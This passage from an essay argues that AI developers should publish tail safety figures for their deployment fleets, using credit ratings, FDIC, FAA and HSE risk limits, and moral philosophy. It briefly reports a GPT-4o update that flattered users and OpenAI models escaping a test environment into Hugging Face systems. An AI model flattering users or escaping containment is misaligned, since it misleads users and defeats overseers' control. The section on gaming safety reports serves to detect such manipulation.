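> The **optician's shopping assistant** handles 16,000 interactions a month, of which 80% are safe. On 4 May the customer replaced its product list, and the assistant stopped checking for allergies before recommending lens solutions. These recommendations account for 2,900 of the 3,200 unsafe interactions. The developer blocked the recommendations on 9 May. The customer's head of digital services will restore the allergy check by 20 May. If fewer than 97% of interactions from 21 May to 3 June are safe, the developer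 will withdraw the assistant and send users to a telephone line.

Blocking the recommendations would leave about 300 unsafe interactions, and the assistant would score roughly 98%. That is above the failing line but below the watch line, so the block is a sensible first step, but the repair is still necessary.

The owner should be one named person with the authority to carry out the repair. The developer also needs someone who can restrict a deployment without asking the sales team that manages the account. Deadlines should depend on how much harm will occur before the repair is finished. The three worst deployments produce about 330 unsafe interactions a day, so giving their owners a month without restricting anything would allow about 10,000 more. The seven deployments at 96% produce about 200 a day from three times the traffic, and a month may be reasonable for them if none of the failures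 is severe.

Restrictions can be narrow. The developer might block one kind of request, remove the assistant's ability to change accounts, or have a person approve certain replies. Withdrawing the assistant is the last step. It creates problems for users who have nowhere else to go, so the optician's entry includes a telephone line.

It helps to agree on the consequence before anything goes wrong. In another of CREFC's examples, an office building had a single tenant whose lease was due to end in May 2013. The loan contract required the owner to set aside $250,000 if the tenant had not renewed by the end of 2012. The owner did not set aside the full amount, which triggered stricter control over the building's cash under terms both sides had already signed. A developer can put similar terms in its customer contracts. It can also commit itself to two limits at once, as managers of corporate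 loan funds do. For example, if it required an average of at least 99% and no more than 1% of interactions in failing deployments, the invented fleet would meet only the first limit.

### Ways to game the report

A developer could improve its report in several ways without making its fleet safer, and most of these leave evidence if the report contains enough figures.

A developer could hide all ten failing deployments by merging them with good ones. Together, the ten have 10,000 more unsafe interactions than the failing line allows. A typical good deployment could have about 1,340 more without failing, so eight of them are enough to offset the excess. If the developer counted these eighteen deployments as one, it would score 97.1% and the report would show no failures. The fleet average would still be 99.4%. A reader could notice that the number of deployments had dropped from 200 to 183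 while traffic stayed the same.

Some merging is legitimate. In *Presale* (2011), a report on a new mortgage pool, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) counts each group of cross-collateralised and cross-defaulted loans as one loan. Such loans share their surpluses, and S&P states the rule next to the average. A developer should likewise publish its counting rule and list everything it has merged since the last report.

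If the developer divided each of its 190 good deployments into ten, failing deployments would drop from 5% to 0.5% of all deployments, but their share of interactions would stay at 2%.

**Moving the failing line.** Lowering the line by one point, to 96%, would reduce the number of failing deployments from ten to three, but expected shortfall would still be 92% and the worst score 80%. When a developer has a good reason to change the line, it can report results under both the old and new lines for a year.

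The developer could hide failures by closing its three worst deployments on the last day of the month, reporting on the 197 still running, and reopening the three under new names a few days later. To prevent this, the report should cover every deployment that was active at any time in the period, and list closures with their final scores. The interactions in the report should also add up to the number the developer billed for. If the table covers 9.95 million and customers paid for 10 million, readers can ask about the difference.

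A change to the scoring formula is the hardest kind to detect from outside, because every figure in the report can be correct under the new formula. Suppose rude replies make up a quarter of the unsafe interactions in each of the seven deployments at 96%. If reviewers stop counting rudeness as unsafe, all seven rise to 97% and pass.

Something similar happened with coverage ratios at S&P. To calculate a ratio, S&P estimated a loan's yearly payments by multiplying its balance by a "loan constant", the year's payments as a share of the loan. Its published constants were mostly higher than the real ones, to allow for bad times: 8.25% for offices, for example, and 10% for hotels. S&P used the published constant or the real one, whichever was higher. In late 2010 its commercial mortgage group replaced the published constant in this rule with the average of the two. For an invented office loan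 of $10 million, with real payments of 6.25% a year and a building that produces $900,000, the change works like this:

| Constant | Yearly payments | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 8.25% | $825,000 | 1.09 |
| Average of the two, 7.25% | $725,000 | 1.24 |
| Real, 6.25% | $625,000 | 1.44 |

The building earns the same in every row. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in a settled order against the head of the group, *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2018). Eight reports on new pools between February and July 2011 did not disclose the new method. For seven of them, the method reduced the loss protection S&P required for its ratings by 25% to 55%. The SEC found that Duka had been negligent, and she paid $7,500 without admitting or denying the findings.

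The SEC had originally alleged much more. *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2015) describes a deliberate attempt to win business from the banks that paid for ratings, and alleges that staff reran the model with the old constants to produce the published ratios. The settlement includes no finding of intent.

S&P made certain admissions and agreed to stop rating this type of pool for a year, according to an SEC press release (2015). It paid more than $58 million to settle this case and two others with the SEC, and $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. NYU's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services*, an entry in a database of enforcement actions, lists a $35 million penalty, $6.2 million in surrendered gains and $0.8 million in interest for the coverage case.

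The 2011 presale covered one of the pools the SEC named. S&P reported an average ratio of 1.20 for that pool and a range of 0.94 to 1.57, so investors had a tail figure as well as an average. Neither figure helped them, because S&P had used different ratios to set the ratings.

Investors exposed the change by comparing the protection behind S&P's top-rated bonds with the protection its published ratios required. In one later pool, S&P gave its top rating to bonds with 14.5% protection, meaning that other bondholders would absorb losses up to 14.5% of the pool first. The SEC says the published ratios would have required about 20%. According to SEC Actions, a legal website, investors then asked questions, senior managers at S&P looked into the ratings and discovered the averaged constants, and S&P withdrew its ratings for two pools.

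A developer can run the same kind of check by keeping a fixed set of old conversations and scoring them again whenever the rules change. If the same conversations score 96% under the old rule and 97% under the new one, the improvement came from the rule change.

### Objections to publishing the tail

Customers may not want anyone to know that their assistant is failing. The table by score band shows that three of the 200 deployments are below 90% without revealing which ones, but a breakdown by industry could reveal them. If the fleet included only one hospital, a row for healthcare would identify it, so the developer should combine categories that contain only a few customers. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names from the public, but not to withhold the count.

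Bank regulation offers a precedent. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, publishes the number of banks on its "problem bank list" every quarter but keeps their names secret. In the second quarter of 2026, the list had 47 banks (S&P Global, 2026), or 1.1% of the 4,238 institutions covered by the FDIC's figures (FDIC, 2026).

The same list shows that small numbers can cause alarm. At the end of 2025 it had grown by three banks, to 60. The Daily Hodl's *US Banks Report $306,100,000 in Unrealized Losses* (2026) said in its headline that the number of problem banks "jumps", but it also quoted the FDIC's statement that 60 banks were 1.4% of the total and within the normal range. A developer can supply the same context by printing the total number of deployments and the figures for earlier periods. The developer still can't stop someone from writing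 "AI firm admits ten unsafe systems", and a competitor that publishes only its average will look better for a while. A common reporting requirement would remove much of this disadvantage for the first developer that reports its tail.

Reporting the cause of each failure also helps. A 2020 study cited the growing number of mortgages on watchlists as evidence that lenders had overstated buildings' income. CREFC (2020) replied that the number had no practical use without the reason for each listing, and noted that the pandemic had closed hotels and shops. CREFC represents the industry that the study criticised, but its point also applies to AI, because ten failures caused by one faulty update need a different response from ten unrelated ones.

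The most serious objection is that a developer required to publish its failures has a reason not to look for them. It could review fewer conversations, choose lenient graders or let customers opt out of review. The separate row for unmeasured deployments partly addresses this. If the developer stopped scoring its three worst deployments, they would move to that row, and the share of interactions in failing deployments would be reported as "between 1.5% and 2%". The top of that range would be no lower than the share reported before, and after a month all three deployments would go on the watchlist for missing scores.

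The developer also needs to benefit from finding its own failures. In one of S&P's other SEC cases, the SEC reduced the penalty because S&P had itself reported the problem, which concerned its monitoring of home-loan ratings. A contract could similarly set no penalty for a failure that the developer finds and repairs by the deadline, and a large one for a failure that a customer or auditor finds first. These terms would not stop a developer from sampling carelessly and never learning what it missed, so someone outside the company has to choose some of the deployments to review.

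### What each audience receives

The public, regulators, auditors and affected customers need different amounts of detail:

| Audience | What it receives | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The average, the table by score band, the tail figures, the scoring and counting rules, and the number of watchlist entries by cause | Customers' names and conversations |
| Regulators | A row for every deployment under a code number, the full watchlist, and details of severe failures | Names, unless a case requires them |
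| Auditors | Conversations from deployments they choose themselves, old and new scoring rules, and billing totals | Personal details that don't affect the score |
| The affected customer | Its own score and watchlist entry, examples of the failures, and any restrictions | Other customers' results |

The developer should tell the affected customer first, without waiting for the monthly report, because the customer can often stop the harm itself. The optician could restore its old product list the same afternoon. It also has to tell the people who followed the assistant's advice, since they are unlikely to read a developer's safety report and may still be using the wrong lens solution.

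A prospective customer such as the hospital administrator would see only the public version, and would learn from it that ten of the 200 deployments fail. The administrator could reasonably then ask whether any of the ten resembles a hospital's deployment, and the developer could answer under a confidentiality agreement.

The versions of the report can differ in detail, but their totals have to match. The SEC alleged in 2015 that, for at least four pools, S&P gave the ratios it actually used to the banks that paid for the ratings, while investors saw different ones. An auditor can guard against this by checking that the regulator's 200 rows add up to the totals in the public table, which shows 55,200 unsafe interactions in 10 million, 16,000 of them below the line.

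## Where harms differ from missed payments

Although an auditor can add up unsafe interactions as they would dollars, nothing cancels an injury the way a dollar repaid by anyone cancels a dollar owed. Each assumption taken from credit therefore needs its own check. Some differences make tail figures more valuable for AI than for loans, others make them less reliable, and several change what the developer should publish.

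### Repayment

The loan on 59 Maiden Lane stayed current while free rent kept its coverage ratio far below 1.0, and the ratio recovered the next quarter. An investor looking at the loan now can reasonably ignore the bad months.

Suppose an assistant that answers questions about medicines has 16,000 interactions a month. Its safety score is 80% for two months and, after a repair, 99.6% for the next ten. It gives 6,400 unsafe answers before the repair and 640 after it. The developer correctly counts it as passing in the last month of the year. But about 91% of the year's unsafe answers came before the repair, and the repair does not reverse the permanent kidney damage a patient suffered from one of them.

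Early detection matters more when nobody can repair the damage later, which strengthens the case for tail figures. A coverage table can describe only the latest accounts, but because the damage lasts, a safety report also needs a running total of the year's unsafe interactions and known injuries, including those from deployments that the developer has since repaired or closed.

Some harms are more like a missed payment because they fade or can be repaired. A customer can forget a rude reply, and an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup. For these harms, the latest score is most of what a reader needs.

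### The size of the loss

A lender can lose the balance of a loan, some interest and the cost of trying to recover the money. KBRA's highest loss estimate in the UBS pool was 94.6%, on a $15.5 million loan, which comes to a loss of about $14.7 million. Bondholders could have estimated the maximum loss on the day they bought.

Exposure does not limit a deployment's harm in this way. An agent that can change a hospital's prescriptions could do more damage in one interaction than a shopping assistant does in a million. The people harmed may also have no connection to the system. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July, they got into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not running the test.

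One of the tail figures, the failing deployments' share of exposure, can understate the harm they do. Failing deployments with only 2% of interactions could account for nearly all the serious harm. The developer should therefore add an estimate of how many people each failing deployment could hurt, including people who don't use it. The *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, similarly defines severity by the effect on people on the ground as well as those aboard.

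### Consent

Investors who buy the riskiest bonds in a mortgage pool know they will take losses first, and they expect a higher return in exchange. When holders of the UBS pool's lowest classes received no interest in April, that followed the terms of the contract. They could also have spread their money over other investments.

A pupil gets no extra return for using the worst assistant in the fleet and usually can't spread the risk over several. The tutoring company, not the pupil, signed a contract with the developer. A patient may not even know that a nurse consulted an AI system.

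Some safety regulators set stricter limits for people who have not chosen a risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 a year for a worker's risk of death. The limit is one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

The case for tail figures is stronger here because the people in the tail have not agreed to the risk or been paid to take it. Their lack of consent also suggests using more than one failing line. If a developer tolerated an unsafe rate of 1% for a customer's trained staff and applied the same factor of ten, it would tolerate 0.1% for patients and pupils. The failing line would then be 99% for staff and 99.9% for patients and pupils.

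### The line itself

Two doctors reading the same transcripts could disagree about how many unsafe answers are too many, even if they agreed on which answers were unsafe. Analysts will agree on whether a building's income covers its loan payments if they have the same accounts.

The British limits began with a recommendation about this problem from Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He wanted the regulator to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, and HSE quotes him as saying in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE published its framework in 1988 and still relies on it. Its 2001 account describes the boundaries as the result of deliberation and negotiation that reflects what the people involved value.

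This difference weakens the headline count. The count of nine loans below 1.0 describes the buildings, but the count of ten failing deployments depends partly on who chose 97% as the line. A developer that picks its own line without consulting anyone is like a borrower who decides how much of each payment is due. The developer can give customers, and the people who depend on them, a say in the choice. The table by score band also helps, because readers can apply their own lines. Someone who would tolerate only one unsafe interaction in 1,000 can see that even the top band, which averages 99.6%, falls short.

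### Harm above the line

The shortfall formula correctly assigns zero shortfall to a loan with a coverage ratio of 1.2. But in the 200-deployment fleet, it leaves out the passing deployments, which produce 71% of the unsafe interactions. It also leaves out the 6,000 unsafe interactions that the line allows the failing deployments.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same pattern in disease. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's overall rate. One of his examples was the number of babies born with Down's syndrome, by the age of the mother:

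| Mother's age | Cases per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% |
| 30 to 34 | 1.3 | 16% | 20% |
| 35 to 39 | 3.7 | 5% | 16% |
| 40 to 44 | 13.1 | 0.95% | 11% |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 0.05% | 2% |

Mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest rates but only 13% of the cases. Mothers under 30 had the lowest individual chance, but there were so many of them that they accounted for about half the cases. Similarly, the fleet's worst three deployments have an unsafe rate 50 times that of the good ones but account for only 18% of the unsafe interactions.

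Rose called finding and treating the people most at risk the "high-risk" strategy. Its advantages are that the treatment suits the person, the person has a reason to accept it, and scarce resources go where they do the most good. A watchlist has the same advantages. But the strategy leaves the underlying causes in place, so each generation produces new people at high risk. The alternative is to lower everyone's risk slightly. Rose calculated from one long-running heart study that lowering blood pressure by 10 mm Hg across a whole population would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

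When a change affects everyone but helps each person only a little, a rare side effect can cancel the benefit. Rose's example is a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. The fleet's good deployments have 9.8 million interactions a month, so a new filter that prevented 9,800 unsafe answers a month would have no net benefit if it also introduced an equally harmful fault in one interaction per 1,000. Rose asked for stronger evidence of safety when a measure adds something new than when it removes a known cause of harm, and a developer could reasonably do the same.

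Rose also showed how comparisons within a group can miss a cause. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was genetic, because only inherited differences would separate the two groups. Similarly, if the underlying model gives bad advice about one drug in every deployment, comparing deployments with one another won't reveal the problem. The developer has to compare the fleet with an earlier model, another company's system or an outside standard.

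Even accurate tail figures are therefore not enough. The developer must also publish the total harm, here all 55,200 unsafe interactions broken down by severity, and the number of injuries it knows about.

### One update can reach every deployment

Borrowers share economic shocks, but the rise in defaults KBRA found among large single-borrower loans took six years, partly because leases and loans end on different dates. An AI developer, by contrast, can change every deployment in a day or two.

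OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company rolled out to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and started restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. A table of failing deployments compiled on 23 April, the day before the rollout began, would have given no warning of the problem.

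A good record can be weak evidence that a fleet is safe. Suppose each of 200 deployments has a 5% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten deployments fail each month, and the number is usually between four and 16. Now suppose instead that failures come only from monthly updates, each with a 5% chance of breaking every deployment. The expected number is still ten a month, but in any given month either all 200 deployments fail or none do. The probability of a year without failures is 0.95^12, or 54%.

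The number of updates limits how precisely we can estimate the share that break the fleet, so reading more conversations doesn't help. After 12 updates without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on that share is still about 22%.

Buying from several developers gives less protection than it may seem to, because different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after accounting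 for shared companies and designs.

The comparison with random choice may exaggerate the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researchers include. For example, if one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, even unrelated models would often choose it. But a hospital that relies on a second system to catch the first one's mistakes will still miss the mistakes they share, whatever the cause.

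Choosing systems that seem different may not prevent shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes differences in what models' answers mean from differences in how models organise their answers. With organisation held roughly constant, choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared failures.

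Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% received none. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had already found that systems trained on the same data reliably gave more of their bad outcomes to the same people. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups such as those defined by race or sex, so a breakdown by group would miss part of it. A count of failing deployments would miss it too, because the same person can be among the few users who get bad outcomes from each deployment that passes.

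Sharing one system can do harm even without a sudden fault. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one of them alone.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a good case in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that most objections to shared algorithms are weaker than critics suppose. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether employers use one algorithm or many. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove. The argument about jobs does not apply to injuries, because no fixed number of people has to be hurt. The argument about ease of repair does apply, since OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day, whereas nobody can reverse a recession that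 quickly.

Shared updates make tail figures less reliable as forecasts, so the developer should report them with the date of the last update, the share of exposure on each version and the largest share that a single change could reach. It should also take a new count soon after each update. It can send updates to a small part of the fleet first, so that a bad one shows up in a few deployments before it reaches the rest.

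The figures need to be separate for each version and group of users. In spring 2026, three changes reduced the quality of Anthropic's Claude Code. Each affected different traffic at different times, so the overall effect looked like what Anthropic called "broad, inconsistent degradation". The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation or reproduce the faults in its tests. These faults affected quality, not safety, but a harmful change could be just as hard to see in combined figures.

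### What compensation leaves out

Courts and insurers put a monetary value on injuries, which is the best reply to the claim that harm isn't a kind of debt. Judges award damages for lost limbs and lives, and insurers set premiums from past claims. A developer could treat the injuries its assistants cause as a cost and cover it with the value the assistants create elsewhere.

The reply is largely right for planning. A rough price for each kind of harm helps a developer with a limited budget decide which repairs to make first. HSE also compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it should save.

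But the amount people would pay to avoid a small risk of death isn't a price at which they would give up their lives. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, and economists would call this amount the value of a statistical life. None of them has agreed to die for $5 million, and anyone who dies can't receive the money.

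Payments also understate the harm, because people claim only when they know what injured them and can prove it. A patient who takes the wrong dose may blame the illness. If one injured person in ten claims successfully, harm worth $1 million appears in the developer's accounts as $100,000. A fall in claims could mean that the assistants have become safer or that victims have given up on claiming.

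Paying for past injuries also doesn't give the developer permission to cause more. A lender repaid in full has no further complaint, but someone compensated for a lost hand may still reasonably object that the injury should never have happened. Compensation therefore doesn't remove the need for tail figures. The developer can publish the number and value of claims it has paid, but it should not subtract paid claims from the injury count.

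### Offsetting one person's harm with another's benefit

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected to choosing policies by adding up everyone's gains and losses. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person gets both. If someone else gets the better health, it does nothing for the person in pain. Similarly, when one loan is secured on 24 properties, income from some can cover the costs of others, but separate borrowers in a pool don't cover each other's costs.

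T. M. Scanlon developed a related test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it, and each person's objection must be weighed against other individuals' objections, not against their sum. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting severe electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

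Kathleen Creel applied this view to hiring algorithms. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, applicants whom every employer's algorithm rejects can reasonably object if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce the number of people rejected everywhere, rather than just change which people are. By the same reasoning, a pupil with a failing homework helper has a strong objection if the developer could repair it cheaply.

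Aggregationists, who favour adding up harms, answer that numbers must matter. Suppose engineers have time to repair only one of two faults. The first will injure one person, and the second will injure 50 people equally badly. Almost everyone would repair the second, but if we compare the injured people only one at a time, their objections are equally strong. Scanlon accepts that numbers can decide between equally serious harms. Aggregationists want to go further, and point out that countries let cars travel faster than walking pace because the time saved is valuable to so many people, even though some will die as a result.

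Scanlon's supporters can reply that traffic risk is small for each person and that nearly everyone who bears it also benefits from the roads, so people could accept it in advance. This reply is much weaker when the risk is concentrated, as in the invented fleet's worst three deployments, whose users get nothing in return for the extra risk.

The fleet average should satisfy neither aggregationists nor people who agree with Scanlon. Aggregationists want to know the total harm and total benefit, and extra safe traffic raises the average without reducing the harm. People who agree with Scanlon want to know how bad things are for the worst-placed user. The objection to offsetting therefore strengthens the case for publishing tail figures, and the aggregationist reply is a second reason to publish totals.

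### Aviation's two measures of risk

Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have to decide what to do when a fault appears in aircraft already in service. According to a draft FAA policy statement, they relied mainly on engineering judgement before the agency introduced TARAM, its method for calculating the risk. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), from a trade association for makers of aircraft parts, announced the new draft of the handbook. The two main calculations, for a fault with a constant failure rate, are:

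fleet risk = occurrences of the fault × chance that one leads to an accident × share of occupants killed × number aboard

individual risk = occurrences per flight hour × chance that one leads to an accident × share of occupants killed

Fleet risk is the number of deaths to expect over the remaining life of the affected aircraft if nobody requires a repair. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying per hour of flight. The FAA gives a separate guideline for each:

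| Decision | Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fault a safety issue? | Fleet risk | 3 expected deaths |
| Is the fault a safety issue? | Individual risk | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Does the repair need urgent action? | Individual risk | 1 in 1 million per flight hour |
| Should the aircraft carry passengers at all? | Individual risk | Not above 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

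Two hypothetical faults, both in aircraft carrying 150 people, show why the FAA uses both measures. The first affects 500 aircraft with 60,000 flight hours left each. The individual risk is one in a billion per hour, a hundredth of the guideline, but the expected number of deaths over the remaining 30 million hours is 4.5. The second affects two aircraft with 3,000 hours left each. The expected number of deaths is only 0.9, but the individual risk is one in a million per hour, ten times the guideline. The first fault resembles the 190 good deployments, and the second resembles the worst three.

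Engineers can't always average individual risk over all flights. When some flights are more dangerous than others, the handbook lets them use the risk on those flights, but only if the dangerous conditions are likely to occur together on a reasonable number of real flights. This requirement keeps them from designing for a case that almost never happens.

The FAA sets a stricter limit on deaths for small aircraft. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people aboard, it leaves the number aboard out of the calculation and sets the guideline at 0.02, which is 3 ÷ 150. An aircraft with 50 people aboard reaches that guideline at one expected death instead of three. A developer could make the same adjustment so that a small clinic's assistant counts as a serious problem after injuring fewer patients than a national assistant would have to.

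The method also produces a deadline, which coverage ratios do not. Engineers calculate how many days it would take for expected deaths to reach a limit, and plan the repair around that number. The invented fleet's worst three deployments produce roughly 330 unsafe interactions a day. If one in 5,000 of these caused a serious injury, and the developer would accept at most one more expected injury before the repair, it would have about 15 days. The FAA treats its limit as a maximum rather than a target, and asks for repairs as soon as reasonably practical. After a fatal airliner crash, the initial limit for preventing a second one falls from three expected deaths to one.

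These figures are guidelines, and the FAA's review board can also consider other factors and how confident it is in the estimates. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) criticised the FAA's earlier guidance for not explaining how to account for uncertainty. The FAA sets no general guidelines for non-fatal injuries because they vary too much, so managers decide case by case. That is a serious gap for AI, since most of the harm an assistant does is unlikely to be fatal.

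### British limits for individuals and for disasters

HSE divides risks into three regions. A risk above one in 1,000 a year for workers, or one in 10,000 a year for the public, is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. In between, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but whoever creates it has to keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

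In the middle region, there is a duty to keep reducing risk, which credit doesn't need. A borrower with a coverage ratio of 1.2 owes the lender no further improvement, but an employer whose workers face a risk of one in 20,000 must still look for ways to reduce it. HSE allows the comparison of costs and benefits to favour safety, so an employer can reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A developer could apply the same rule to passing deployments, where most of the fleet's unsafe interactions occur.

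HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was one in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. A developer that set its threshold for failure this loosely would list no failing deployments, and only the duty to keep improving would have any effect.

HSE also gives a real example of a reassuring average. Between 1994 and 1999, the public's average yearly risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide was one in 1,510,000, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some landlords avoided simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. If half the deaths had occurred among 1% of the population, the yearly risk for that 1% would have been about one in 30,000. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity about annual checks, and said that such concerns in effect override the averaged figures.

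HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of one death a century, which would be very low if the deaths happened separately. The criterion therefore takes account of how many people a single event could kill, which neither a total nor an individual risk would show. HSE later estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. For a fleet, the equivalent is the number of people one bad update could seriously harm before the developer could withdraw it.

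HSE recognises that regulators may base strict limits for individuals on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, which alarms people and can lead to spending out of proportion to the benefits. A developer that published the worst imaginable result for every deployment would have the same problem, so its estimates should describe situations that users are likely to encounter.

Both regulators measure the risk to a person over time, while a safety score measures the risk in one interaction. If a pupil has ten conversations a month with an assistant that scores 80%, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe conversation is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With a score of 99.6%, the chance is 4%. A developer can calculate this monthly risk for typical and heavy users from figures it already has. Estimating the risk of injury is harder because AI developers have no record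 of how often an unsafe answer injures someone. The FAA, by comparison, uses historical records to estimate the share of occupants killed in each kind of accident. Until AI developers have such records, any figure for expected injuries should be a range, with the assumed injury rate stated beside it.
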